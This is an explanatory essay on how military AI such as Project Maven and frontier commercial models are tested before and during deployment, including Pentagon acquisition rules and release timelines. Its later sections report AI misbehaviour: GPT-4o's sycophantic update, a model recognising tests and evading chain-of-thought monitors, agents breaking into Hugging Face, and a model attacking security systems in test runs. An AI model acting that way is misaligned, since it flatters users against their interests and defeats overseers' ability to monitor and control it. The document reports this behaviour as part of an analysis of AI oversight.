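A model can score well on one region's video and badly on another's for two reasons, the simpler being that the new region may contain fewer of the objects it detects. Suppose a detector finds 80 of the 100 vehicles in an hour of video from a town, and also draws 20 boxes around things that aren't vehicles. In an hour of video from scrubland with only 10 vehicles, it finds 8 and again draws 20 false boxes. Its recall is still 80%, but the share of its boxes that are wrong has risen from 20% to about 71%.

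The other reason is that a neural network learns whatever patterns helped it match the labels in its training pictures, including patterns in the background. If nearly every car in those pictures was on a road between buildings, the model may partly rely on the road. If the pictures contained no goats, it never had to learn how a goat differs from a crouching person. Snow or dust can cause the same trouble by changing how familiar objects look. In the last row below, the unfamiliar scenery also makes the detector itself less reliable:

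| Invented test | Vehicles present | Vehicles found | False boxes | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Town like the training video | 100 | 80 | 20 | 80% | 80% |
| Scrubland, detector equally reliable | 10 | 8 | 20 | 29% | 80% |
| Scrubland, detector less reliable | 10 | 5 | 40 | 11% | 50% |

An average over many kinds of object can also mislead. A detector that recognises 90 per cent of 900 cars but only 10 per cent of 100 rocket launchers recognises 82 per cent of the objects overall.

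### The first weeks in use

A few days into the December deployment, the software identified people, cars and types of building correctly about 60 per cent of the time, according to Government Executive. The team refined the algorithm six times in about eight days, and the figure rose to about 80 per cent. Shanahan said the new site had more scrub and fewer buildings than some of the training video, and had animals that did not appear in any of it. Analysts corrected the mistakes they noticed, and the team used the corrections to improve the model.

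Government Executive doesn't say whether these percentages measure precision, recall or something else, or how many objects the team checked. The improvement is plausible, because a model usually gets better when engineers adjust it with local examples. For the same reason, the 80 per cent applies only to that site, and the figure might have started near 60 again at the next one.

Allen wrote that month that the software was getting strong praise from the analysts who used it. Manson later gave a very different account, telling Hendrix that the first algorithms worked badly with the military's older computer systems and put boxes around everything. The boxes also flickered, because the software processed each frame of video separately and might detect a man in one frame and miss him in the next. The flicker distracted the analysts, who soon stopped using the software. Kraus writes that they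 disconnected it.

Manson's account is probably more accurate. Allen wrote within weeks of the deployment, when the Pentagon was publicising it as a success, while Manson interviewed hundreds of people over several years. Some users may also have liked the idea of the software more than its first version.

Maven then sent someone who understood the analysts' work to sit with them. This person persuaded them to try again and helped adjust how the software marked objects. A solid blob over a man could hide a weapon on his shoulder, while an outline would not. During a live raid, the software eventually detected someone hiding in bushes whom nobody watching had seen. Even sceptics on the project began to change their minds. But according to Kraus, more than half of its detections were still wrong.

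That may be consistent with the 80 per cent figure. A detector that finds 80 of 100 objects and also draws 100 false boxes has a recall of 80 per cent, but 56 per cent of its boxes are wrong. This would fit Manson's description of software that picked up everything.

### Who tested it

Shanahan said in mid-November that the team had just finished one round of testing and validation and was testing and evaluating the algorithms with small drones. He did not say who ran the tests, what score the software had to reach or what score it got. The published accounts of the deployment don't include this information either.

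They also mention no evaluation by the Pentagon's independent operational test office. Work sent copies of his memo to the office's director and dozens of other officials, but gave the office no task. The office may still have played a part, since some records of Maven are secret. But the legal requirement for an operational test before full-rate production was unlikely to involve the office, because software can be copied without a production line.

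The best public evidence on Maven's checks concerns a later period. The DoD Inspector General's *Evaluation of Contract Monitoring and Management for Project Maven* (2022) examined four contracts and a research agreement that the military awarded between September 2018 and February 2020. The evaluators found that the team had managed its contractors properly and inspected the algorithms' performance each time it tested or fielded a new version. However, the team had not formally written down its measures and procedures. It did so by October 2021, almost four years after the first deployment, as it prepared to hand the project to another organisation.

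The evaluators assessed how the contracts were supervised, so a good result doesn't show that the software was accurate. The contracting officer had appointed the head of Maven as the technical monitor, responsible for checking the contractors' work. The Pentagon keeps its operational testers separate from programme managers to avoid this kind of conflict of interest. An earlier Inspector General evaluation of Maven, from November 2019, is classified.

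Independent testers would have struggled to keep up with Maven. A two-week test of the first version would have finished when the team had already replaced that version six times. Each change could also introduce a fault. For instance, training the model to ignore goats could make it miss crouching people. Testers can check for such faults by running every new version on a fixed set of labelled video that the developers never see, which takes only hours. The public accounts don't show whether Maven did this in 2017.

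Cukor believed that using AI in war before it was reliable was the only way to improve it and teach troops to trust it. *Inside the rise of Project Maven and AI warfare*, an excerpt from Manson's book, calls his push to use "minimally tested systems in hot wars" one of his most controversial decisions. Cukor was partly right, because only working analysts could show the team that a blob might hide a weapon just when an analyst needed to see it. But the team could have found the flicker by playing recorded video to a few analysts in the United States. Testers could also have run the software on recordings from East Africa before anyone relied on it there.

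### Who accepted the risk, and what limited it

Work's memo doesn't name anyone to accept the remaining risk, and the published accounts don't identify an official who formally did so. In practice, several people shared the decision. Work wanted AI in the field by the end of the year and received monthly reports. The Under Secretary of Defense for Intelligence oversaw the project, with a steering group of senior officials. Shanahan said openly that the first algorithms would be imperfect and called the approach "prototype warfare". Cukor told his team not to break the law but was less concerned about breaking policy, according to Manson.

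She told Hendrix that Maven chose Somalia partly because a failure there would attract less attention, and partly because someone on the team knew a commander there. The first reason did more to protect the project than to protect Somalis, who could be harmed if a false detection misled an analyst.

The nature of the task did limit the danger. Experts had advised the Pentagon to begin with a narrow problem in which lives weren't at stake and an occasional failure wouldn't be disastrous. Analysts still watched the same video themselves, and the software could not fire a weapon. A bad version did little harm because they could disconnect it and work as they had before. A soldier who switched off a faulty jammer, by contrast, lost his protection against radio-controlled bombs.

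For the same reason, the case for hurrying was weaker than it was for mine-resistant trucks. People may have died because video went unwatched, but nobody had estimated how many lives the first version of Maven would save. Shanahan's main argument for speed was competition with China, which he said was investing billions of dollars in AI.

Even in 2017 the task was close to targeting. Shanahan said in the OTH interview that the map coordinates from Minotaur would "allow for targeting and other operational activities". Cukor said in July that AI would not be selecting targets any time soon, but Manson writes that Cukor and his supporters had intended from the outset to use AI to target people and objects. Both can be true if Cukor wanted AI targeting but believed it was years away.

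### From marking objects to finding targets

By the end of 2018 the military was using Maven at more than 60 sites, at least eight of them in Afghanistan. Google had supplied some of the algorithms but decided not to renew its contract after employees protested. After the contract ended in 2019, another company maintained Google's algorithms until Apple bought that company in early 2020 and stopped the work. Shanahan had said in 2017 that an algorithm might be obsolete after six months, so losing the people who update it is a serious problem.

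Cukor also wanted a single display for all the military's information. Palantir, a data-analysis company, developed what became the Maven Smart System, which combines data from satellites, drones, radars and intelligence reports and identifies possible targets. Kraus, Hendrix and DefenseScoop's reporting give these stages in its growth:

| Date | What the military used Maven for | Reported scale |
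|---|---|---|
| December 2017 | Marking objects in drone video | One known site |
| 2018 | Analysing drone video, text, photographs and security-camera footage | More than 60 sites |
| 2020 | First trials in targeting, by the Army's 18th Airborne Corps | Not published |
| 2022 | Finding Russian targets and passing their locations to Ukraine | Up to 267 in one day |
| 2026 | Helping to choose and strike targets in Iran | 13,000 targets struck in 38 days |

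The figure for Iran comes from Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, who credited Maven with helping to make the strikes possible. Another official said the number of users had grown from about 50,000 in January to over 100,000 (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). Both officials were promoting the system, and neither figure measures its accuracy. Manson pointed out to Hendrix that the pace of the strikes wasn't necessarily due to AI.

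In March 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered that the Maven Smart System become a programme of record, with stable funding, by the end of September. He also moved its oversight from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite images, to Stanley's office. The Reuters story *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (Newsmax, 2026) reports that the limit on Palantir's contract had risen from $480 million to $1.3 billion. It also reports that Maven used Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, and that the Pentagon had recently declared Anthropic a supply chain risk in a dispute over safety limits. As with Google, the military had come to depend on a supplier that disagreed with it about how to use the product.

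Maven's use has also spread well beyond combat. Edwards (2026) reports in *Cameron Stanley* that the system supported logistics, readiness and budgeting by September. Croxton (2026), in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*, quotes Stanley as saying it had replaced "six, eight, ten" other systems. In November the Coast Guard included Maven in its modernisation plan, according to Harper (2026) in *Coast Guard's updated Force Design plan includes Maven Smart System*.

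The military made these changes by extending software it already had to another kind of data or another headquarters. None of them required a new weapon that would obviously need a new test. But evidence that was good enough for counting cars may not be good enough for helping to choose a target, where a mistake matters much more.

### Human review at higher speed

Palantir says its software doesn't make lethal decisions and people remain responsible for selecting and approving targets. Human approval was also the main safeguard in 2017, but how well it works depends on how much time those people have. An official told Manson that image recognition had raised the number of targets the United States could hit in a day from under 100 to 1,000, and that language models had raised it to 5,000. These figures describe capacity, while the actual strikes on Iran averaged about 340 a day.

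Suppose 20 people each spend 12 hours a day reviewing proposed targets. Each target gets 144 minutes of one person's time if there are 100 a day, about 14 minutes if there are 1,000, and less than three if there are 5,000. The military can add reviewers or let software handle the routine checks, but if software does them, the reviewers are relying on the system they are supposed to be checking. One officer described approving the algorithm's conclusions in quick succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept."

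Maven's accuracy matters more when people work this way. In tests, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts working with the 18th Airborne Corps, according to the newsletter article *Maven, a system that analyzes satellite data to identify targets*. Software that is less accurate than the analysts can still help them. If they miss 16 per cent of objects and the software misses 40 per cent, and their misses are unrelated, together they will miss only about 6 per cent. The benefit is smaller in practice because both tend to miss the same well-hidden objects. The analysts also have to examine the whole image, because if they look only where the software has drawn a box, they will not find the objects it missed.

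### Known errors and suspected ones

Maven's supporters believe it can prevent some of the mistakes people make in war. One member of the team, who had seen American forces fire on their own side in 2011, told Manson that an algorithm would never have taken that shot. "The machine can't be worse than a human," he said. In the test figures above, the machine was worse than humans at identifying objects. Another member blamed Google's resistance for the American drone strike that killed 10 civilians in Kabul in 2021, arguing that better AI would have saved them. Maven wasn't involved in that strike. It might have helped, but only if it had detected what the people watching overlooked, and nobody has shown that it would have.

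The supporters' strongest evidence comes from Ukraine. The 18th Airborne Corps overcame early technical problems and passed along as many as 70 possible targets on some days. This shows that experienced staff, unlike the first analysts in Somalia, found the system useful over a long period, but it doesn't show how many of the targets were correct.

Critics fear that faster targeting will lead commanders to order more strikes, including in places where civilians are at risk. Mistakes could then increase even if the software became more accurate. If 2 per cent of 100 strikes hit the wrong place, there are 2 mistakes. If better software halves that rate but commanders order 1,000 strikes, there are 10. A Google engineer who opposed the company's work on Maven complained that people who said the project would save lives never really specified how.

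The documented errors are mostly recognition failures, namely the false boxes and flickering in Somalia and the software's lower score against human analysts. Manson told Hendrix that the technology remained "extremely shonky" for years after its first successes. The suspected errors are more serious. According to Manson, some critics believe that military AI has already led to civilian deaths, but a death in a strike planned with Maven isn't enough to show that Maven caused it. The cause might be an old database entry or a commander's decision. *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, March 2026) noted that key details of AI's use in Iran remained largely hidden, including which decisions the military was automating and how well the AI performed. To tell whether Maven contributed to a mistaken strike, investigators would need to know what it displayed, what the operator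 checked and how long the operator had to decide.

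## Military software and AI that is tested by being used

Project Maven's engineers could revise their software within days and copy it for almost nothing, while mechanics had to fit a new suspension to each mine-resistant truck individually. Officials are more willing to send out unfinished software than unfinished trucks because leaving a fault in seems less risky when engineers can correct it the following week.

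Slow testing also works badly for software because, as with Maven, the results soon apply only to a version that nobody uses any more. The Defense Innovation Board (2018), a panel of outside advisers to the Pentagon, told buyers to stop managing software like hardware. It advised them to accept a 70 per cent solution within months and improve it every few weeks. It also wanted automated tests throughout development instead of an operational test at the end.

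But cheap copying spreads faults as quickly as it spreads fixes, because a programming error reaches everyone who installs the update.

### The software acquisition pathway

Congress created a separate buying route for software in December 2019 and codified it five years later as section 3603 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code, *Software acquisition pathways*. Under it, the Secretary of Defense must aim for software that works in operational use within a year of the first spending commitment, with new capabilities at least once a year after that. The detailed rules are in the Department of Defense's Instruction 5000.87, *Operation of the Software Acquisition Pathway* (2020).

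A programme starts with a short statement of what the users need. The organisation that represents the users approves the statement and agrees to provide people who will try the software and comment on it. The decision authority approves the plans for buying and testing, and confirms that the programme is ready to begin. The developers then build a minimum viable product, an early version that users can try, and improve it until it is good enough to release for real work. For ordinary applications, that first release must be in operational use within the year, "including appropriate operational test". Software inside a weapon follows the weapon's schedule, and the programme must assess how a software fault could endanger people.

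The pathway therefore keeps operational testing but divides it among the releases. The Department of Defense's *Operational and Live Fire Test and Evaluation of Software* (2024), a manual from the operational test office, lists the checks at each step. Developers run regression tests, which show whether a change has broken something that used to work. Operational testers assess the software with trained users in realistic conditions, and must run their own independent test if the developers' data are not good enough. They also confirm that users can return to the previous version if an update fails.

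After release, automated tools monitor the system for security problems and poor performance. Faults the testers missed and complaints to the help desk guide the next round of tests. At least once a year, users judge whether the software has helped them enough to justify its cost.

A military system normally needs an official's security authorisation to operate, which could hold up frequent updates. Under a continuous authorisation, its developers can keep releasing new versions as long as automated checks and monitoring show that the risk remains acceptable.

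The pathway drops the single large test before full-rate production. Software on the pathway doesn't count as a major programme by default, however much it costs, so the legal duty to report to Congress before full-rate production usually doesn't apply. The operational test office approves the test strategy only if the programme is on its oversight list. Programmes send data to the Pentagon's buying office twice a year, but the instruction says officials will not use the data for programme oversight.

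These rules are fairly demanding on paper but have a short record in practice. DefenseScoop (2025) reported that in March 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered all parts of the department to adopt the pathway as their "preferred" way to develop software. Two weeks later Albon wrote that relatively few programmes used the fast-buying tools named in the order, although the tools had existed for years.

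### When use can serve as a test

Use can reveal faults that a test misses. If a chatbot gives a particular kind of wrong answer once in every 100,000 replies, a test of 1,000 questions has only a 1 per cent chance of finding it. If the chatbot gives 1.7 million replies a day, it will make the mistake about 17 times a day.

Somebody still has to notice the mistake and report it. The mistakes must also do little harm, or harm that people can undo, and the correction has to reach every copy. These conditions fit into one rough formula:

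expected harm = *h* × (1 / (*q* × *r*) + *m* × *t*)

Here *h* is the harm from one mistake, *q* is the chance that a user notices it, and *r* is the chance that a user who notices it reports it. *m* is the number of mistakes a day, and *t* is the number of days from the first report until every copy has the fix. The formula assumes that one report is enough to start the repair, which is optimistic.

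If users notice one mistake in 20 and report a tenth of those, the chatbot will make about 200 mistakes over about 12 days before anyone reports one. If the fix takes another ten days, the chatbot will make 170 more.

| Invented case | Mistakes up to the first report | Mistakes while the fix spreads | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard to notice, fixed in 10 days | 200 | 170 | 370 |
| Users report half of all mistakes, fixed in 10 days | 2 | 170 | 172 |
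| Hard to notice, fixed in 60 days | 200 | 1,020 | 1,220 |

A bigger deployment isn't automatically a better test, because more users bring the first report of a mistake sooner but don't reduce the number of mistakes that happen before someone reports one.

Maven's first users could readily notice the software's faults because they watched the same video it analysed. Their corrections helped raise its reported accuracy from about 60 to about 80 per cent. The Navy learned much less from its carriers' torpedo-warning system, which some crews rarely used.

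Mistakes by language models are harder to notice than an object detector's mistaken box around a goat, because an invented regulation can look just like a real one. Automatic monitoring can detect a crash or a slow reply, but it will usually miss a fluent false statement, which users will report to the help desk only if they know enough to doubt it.

Maven's mistakes did little harm when it marked objects for analysts who could ignore it. They could have done much more in the 2026 campaign against Iran. Central Command used Anthropic's Claude through Maven to generate and prioritise about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to War on the Rocks' *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*. If 1 per cent of those targets had been wrong and the errors had gone unnoticed that day, the list would have included about ten mistaken targets. Human reviewers might have caught some of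 them, but correcting the software can't undo a strike.

Getting a fix to every copy can be hard. New settings for the roadside-bomb jammers took weeks to reach units in Iraq. Section 3603 calls for figures on the time from finding a security weakness to having a patch available, but not on the time until the last unit installs it, which could be much longer on a ship or at a remote base.

A fix can spread much faster on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's online portal for commercial AI models, because users share a central service. But a change to the underlying model could correct one fault and disrupt some of the portal's custom agents, which are models set up to do particular tasks. Edwards reported that the portal supported more than 100,000 of these agents by July 2026. Checking just 20 answers from each would mean checking more than two million, which is practical only with automated tests.

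### The January 2026 strategy memo

On 9 January 2026 Hegseth signed an AI strategy for the Department of War (2026). It set up seven "pace-setting projects", each with a single leader and monthly progress reports. One was GenAI.mil, which was meant to give three million military and civilian staff access to leading AI models. Another would develop AI agents for managing battles, from planning a campaign to carrying out attacks. Hegseth wanted the intended users to demonstrate early versions of the projects within six months.

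He told the Chief Digital and AI Office to measure how quickly the projects deployed and updated their systems. He also listed test and evaluation among the areas with "blockers" that the department must eliminate, along with security authorisations, contracting and hiring. A new Barrier Removal Board would meet monthly and could waive any requirement not in a statute.

The board's power to waive rules matters more for software than for trucks. Congress wrote the main test requirements for major weapons into law, so the board can't waive them. But most of the detailed rules for testing software are in the Pentagon's own instructions and manuals, and the board may be able to waive those.

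The memo also directed the AI office to work with suppliers so that the military could deploy the latest models within 30 days of their public release. This ability would be a primary criterion in choosing suppliers. By comparison, when the operational test office oversees an urgent programme, it must receive the test plans 60 days before testing begins.

Thirty days could be enough to rerun existing automated tests, but not to design a good test of a new military use. Testers would have more time if companies gave them a model before its public release. Members of the public would also find some faults during those 30 days, though probably few that appear only when an officer uses the model to plan an operation.

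Hegseth justified the pace by writing that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The memo doesn't define "alignment". In AI research, the word means how well a system's behaviour matches what people intend, so he may have been accepting that AI might sometimes act against its users' intentions. But the passage is about the speed of learning and deployment, so he may instead have meant agreement among the department's offices and been accepting some poor coordination.

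On either reading, he was making the comparison in the cost-of-delay formula without giving numbers. He could be right about a chatbot that drafts letters, since people can correct a bad letter. But the memo also applies the same judgement to AI that helps choose targets, where it is much harder to defend.

The public text provides for some learning from use. Hegseth asked for feedback from operators "within days not years", criteria for sound experiments, and measures of how much the AI was used and how it affected military missions. But the only benchmark of the models that he ordered with a deadline was for "objectivity", in a passage about ideological bias, and the AI office had 90 days to produce it. He set no minimum score for accuracy or reliability.

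### What the department put into use

GenAI.mil opened in December 2025, a month before the memo, and at first offered a version of Google's Gemini. It had almost 1.7 million users by the start of July (Kelley, 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*). More than half of the intended workforce had therefore tried the portal, but the user count doesn't measure whether its answers were right.

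OpenAI said in mid-June that ChatGPT would join the portal in "early July" (Konkel and Kelley, 2026, *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in 'early July', OpenAI says*). The department added ChatGPT and xAI's Grok on 31 August, 76 days after that article was published (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*).

Tucker (2026), in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*, reported that ChatGPT was approved for unclassified work after months of security testing. The 30-day target evidently did not force officials to rush this release. Later versions could arrive much faster, however, because updating a model already on the portal is easier than connecting a new supplier.

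Security testing can show whether outsiders could break into the system or whether it might leak data, but not how often ChatGPT gives a supply officer a wrong answer. To measure that, testers have to ask it a supply officer's questions and check the replies.

The new tools' first uses carry fairly low risks. TechRadar's *Pentagon launches ChatGPT and Grok models tailored to 'warfighter needs'* describes using ChatGPT for routine office work and long documents, and Grok for market research and supply-chain management. People can usually correct mistakes in this work if they find them before acting on them.

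War on the Rocks reports that on 1 May the department also raised the number of AI companies authorised for its most highly classified networks from one to eight. But the department missed the July deadline for the first demonstrations of the pace-setting projects, and by mid-August it had made no statement about their progress. The missed deadline left outsiders without the evidence that the demonstrations were supposed to provide, though it doesn't show that the projects failed.

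### The critics and the department's case

The magazine Inkstick objected that the strategy measured success "by the rate at which new technologies are adopted and deployed", not by reliability or performance. That is slightly unfair, because Hegseth had also asked for measures of mission impact, but he was much more specific about speed than about how well the AI had to work.

War on the Rocks made a more useful criticism. Its article welcomed the removal of old barriers as long overdue, but argued that the department had not built enough capacity to evaluate what it was deploying. It cited HalluLens, a 2025 benchmark on which leading models gave false answers to between 27 and 85 per cent of short factual questions. The newest models may do better, but the wide range is still a good reason to test each model on the work it will do.

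The article also warned that limiting evaluation to 30 days could defeat the purpose of the deadline, because troops would stop using models whose weaknesses nobody had explained to them. Maven's first analysts did that when they disconnected the software. The opposite danger is that people trust a well-written answer too much. Good test results would help with both problems because users would know when to rely on a model and when to check it.

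Supporters of faster buying share some of this concern. A piece published by the Council on Foreign Relations argued for taking more risk in defence purchases but warned that the reforms would fail if they undermined the testing of new capabilities. In *What to Watch as Pentagon Implements AI, Innovation Reforms*, experts told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the January strategies could organise the military's scattered technology efforts more effectively.

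The department's main answer is that delay is the greater danger. "Speed defines victory in the AI era," said Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, in GovCIO Media & Research's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*. His argument, made when the strategy came out, doesn't address the later complaint about the capacity to evaluate models. Edwards mentions a more practical answer, a pilot project in which AI agents do some of the paperwork for security authorisations. That could save time without removing a test, if people check what the agents write.

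By the autumn of 2026, the rules had changed somewhat in the direction critics wanted. Vance (2026) reports in *DOW CIO Issues Instruction to Accelerate Mission Software* that a new software instruction took effect on 8 September. The instruction reaffirmed the software pathway and directed programmes to plan testing early and connect operational evaluations to the automated systems that build and deliver software. Programmes must also review and security-test any code written by AI, and may use only AI services with a formal cybersecurity authorisation.

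According to the Council on Foreign Relations, President Trump's later memo on AI and national security brought the testing of leading models inside the government's national security organisations and made assurance a contract term. Under the memo, AI must perform reliably, cope with unexpected conditions and follow the commander's intent. Following the commander's intent is close to what researchers mean by alignment. These terms could give testers a firmer basis for rejecting a model than the January strategy did, but only if officials turn them into tests with pass marks.

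Congress could also limit what the Barrier Removal Board can waive by putting requirements into law, since the board cannot waive legal requirements. Both armed services committees included teams to oversee and assess AI models in their versions of the 2026 defence act, the Institute for National Strategic Studies noted.

The dispute with Anthropic showed another limit on learning from use. A judge overturned the Pentagon's decision to label the company a supply chain risk, but Michael said Claude would be gone from the department's systems by the end of September anyway, according to the Turkish newspaper Yeniçağ's *ABD ordusunda yeni yapay zeka dönemi*. Operators who used Claude during the Iran campaign may have learned which of its suggestions to distrust. A replacement will make different mistakes, so much of that experience won't apply to it. The same problem will arise, usually on a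 smaller scale, whenever the department replaces a model to meet its 30-day target.

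## How long frontier AI models are tested before release

If the Pentagon meets its 30-day target for deploying a new commercial AI model, most of what anyone knows about the model by then will come from its developer's pre-release tests. The developers of these frontier models (general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time) largely decide for themselves how long to test them.

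### From a trained model to a release

A company first pretrains a model to learn patterns from a huge body of text. Engineers then train it further on examples of good answers and reward it for answers that score well. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company, which makes ChatGPT, tested its trained models at the time. Staff gave each model fixed sets of questions on subjects such as mathematics and coding. Experienced employees talked to it at length and judged whether its answers seemed right. Safety testers checked how it responded to malicious requests and to people asking about suicide or their health.

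If the model might be more capable than earlier ones, OpenAI also tested whether it could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon. People inside and outside the company tried to get the model to break its rules, which the industry calls red-teaming. The last step was an A/B test, in which OpenAI gave the new model to a small number of users and compared their ratings and usage patterns with those of other users.

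This sequence resembles the Pentagon's. The fixed questions are like developmental tests, and the A/B test gives the product to ordinary users, as an operational test does. But an operational test measures whether a unit completed its mission, while the A/B test mainly measured whether people liked the model.

When a company releases a major model, it publishes a system card, a report on the model's tests and safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers training data, OpenAI's own use of the model, the model's abilities in biology, chemistry, cybersecurity and improving AI, and the safeguards against misuse. Because the company that wants to release the model writes the card, the card is closer to a programme manager's report than to one from the Pentagon's operational test office.

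Outside testers have recently gained more access. On 16 November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations to examine its models from inside the company. One of them, Apollo Research, will have six people there for four months to study whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its public reports, including evidence behind its conclusions, but may not do so simply because a finding is unfavourable. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi approved of the choice of testers but objected that the terms fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised evaluators. The agreements came too late to affect GPT-6.2, which OpenAI released the day after they were signed.

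### Months of testing, then days

OpenAI gave testers six months with GPT-4, which it released in March 2023. By April 2025 it was giving them days, sometimes less than a week, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*, which relayed a Financial Times investigation. One tester called this "reckless". The Financial Times had spoken to eight people familiar with the work. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) adds that the tests had become less thorough.

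For later models, the public record gives dates of announcements rather than the length of the tests:

| Model | Date | Time for testing | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Six months | Press report |
| New OpenAI models | By April 2025 | Days, sometimes less than a week | Press report citing eight people |
| OpenAI's downloadable model | July 2025 | Postponed indefinitely for more tests, a week before its planned release | Company claim |
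| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | 27 days from the announcement of extra tests to the first release | Company claim |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Planned for October 2026 | Shelved on 28 September after internal tests | Press report, confirmed by the company |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 November 2026 | Released 50 days after OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 | Company announcements |

The tests of the 2026 models could have been longer or shorter than these intervals, so the table doesn't show whether testing has returned to about the six months GPT-4 had. The table also covers only one company.

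Part of the drop from months to days may be harmless, because software can put thousands of questions to a model overnight. But some faults take time to appear, no matter how many computers run the tests. A five-day test can't show whether people become emotionally dependent on a chatbot after three months of use. Red-teamers also need time to learn a new model's weak points.

A six-month test would not fit the way OpenAI now releases models. Between May 2024 and April 2025, it made five major updates to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Six months of testing would have spanned two or three of them.

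### An update that flattered its users

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began to release another GPT-4o update. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it tried to please users even when it should have disagreed with them. It validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. VentureBeat (2025) reported that it also supported delusions and destructive ideas. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

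The update combined several changes, each of which had looked like an improvement on its own. One added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. People sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them, so this reward probably favoured agreement. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward, which had limited flattery. This was an integration failure, like the one with the roadside-bomb jammers.

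The combined update did well on the fixed questions, and users in the A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody specifically reported sycophancy. OpenAI had researchers studying related problems, but its release process included no test for sycophancy. It weighed the good results against a few testers' unease and released the update.

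A larger A/B test wouldn't have helped, because it would still have measured only what people preferred. If 60 per cent of people prefer a flattering answer, testing a million people instead of 100 would remove the doubt about that preference, but it wouldn't show whether the flattery was good for them.

The Navy's key requirements for the P-8A patrol aircraft left out finding submarines, and the testers added it. OpenAI's published rules for ChatGPT's behaviour, the Model Spec, already prohibited sycophancy, but the company had no test for it. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that it was concerning to see OpenAI deploy a model whose goals so clearly differed from the ones the company wanted.

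The episode lasted about five days. The update reached the last users on Friday 25 April, and by Sunday OpenAI could see from user feedback and its own monitoring that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before a conversation, to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

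But restoring the old model could not undo the effects of advice people had already followed. The fault was also unusually easy to find, because it appeared in ordinary conversations.

OpenAI admitted that releasing the update had been "the wrong call". It said it would add sycophancy tests and let volunteers try some models before release. It also promised that faults such as deception and unreliability could block a release even when the A/B results looked good.

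### The case for learning from use

OpenAI also concluded that its tests would never catch everything. It says it tests extensively before release for severe dangers it already knows about, such as help with biological weapons. For subtler problems, it wrote, "real-world use helps us spot problems and understand what matters most to users". The industry calls releasing AI systems in stages and learning from their use "iterative deployment".

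A good argument for this is that testers can't easily write questions for a use that barely exists yet. OpenAI wrote that people had begun to ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had seen much less of a year earlier. As with military software, it is sensible to reserve this kind of learning for faults that do little harm before someone corrects them.

The GPT-4o update is weaker evidence for iterative deployment than it first appears. Some testers had partly noticed the problem, and a simple test for flattery would probably have caught it. Users' reactions also helped cause the problem, and a company that trains its models on what users like can't rely on those users to object when a model pleases them too much.

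Learning from use works even less well for a model that people can download. In July 2025 Altman postponed OpenAI's downloadable model because, once its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) were out, "they can't be pulled back", according to The Hans India's *Sam Altman Confirms Indefinite Delay of OpenAI’s Open-Source Model Over Safety*. OpenAI could replace GPT-4o for everyone within a day because it ran on the company's own computers, but it would be unable to replace copies that people had downloaded to theirs.

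Newer models may also be harder to judge, both in tests and in use. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, quotes passages from the system card reporting that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra did. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, good results before release are weaker evidence of how it will behave in use, which is a reason to monitor it closely after release. That monitoring will reveal less, though, if the model can evade it.

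### The slowdowns of 2026

AI models can cause harm before they are released. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists several incidents from 2026 that happened while companies were training or evaluating models, including a break-in by OpenAI's agents at the AI company Hugging Face in July. After the break-in, OpenAI paused some of its frontier training for two weeks to isolate its systems better and expand its monitoring. It held back a large training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

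On 7 August OpenAI said it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, its next model. It expanded safety tests and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security rules, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). This may have been the first public case of a frontier company slowing a model specifically because of its cyber abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026).

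By 1 September OpenAI had concluded that Astra was at the critical level. Under the company's rules, a model reaches that level if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. In one evaluation Astra found and exploited two such flaws.

The evidence that Astra was safe enough to release also came mainly from OpenAI. The company reported that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of forbidden cyber requests in tests designed to get around its restrictions, compared with 59 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Another test simulated conditions like those of the Hugging Face break-in. Without its normal safeguards, Sol tried to attack the surrounding security systems in 56 per cent of runs, while Astra did so in none.

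Even 100 runs without an attack would be consistent with a true attack rate of up to 3 per cent, by the calculation used earlier for helmets. That calculation also assumes that whatever is tested behaves as it would in real use, as a helmet does, but a model that recognises tests may behave differently.

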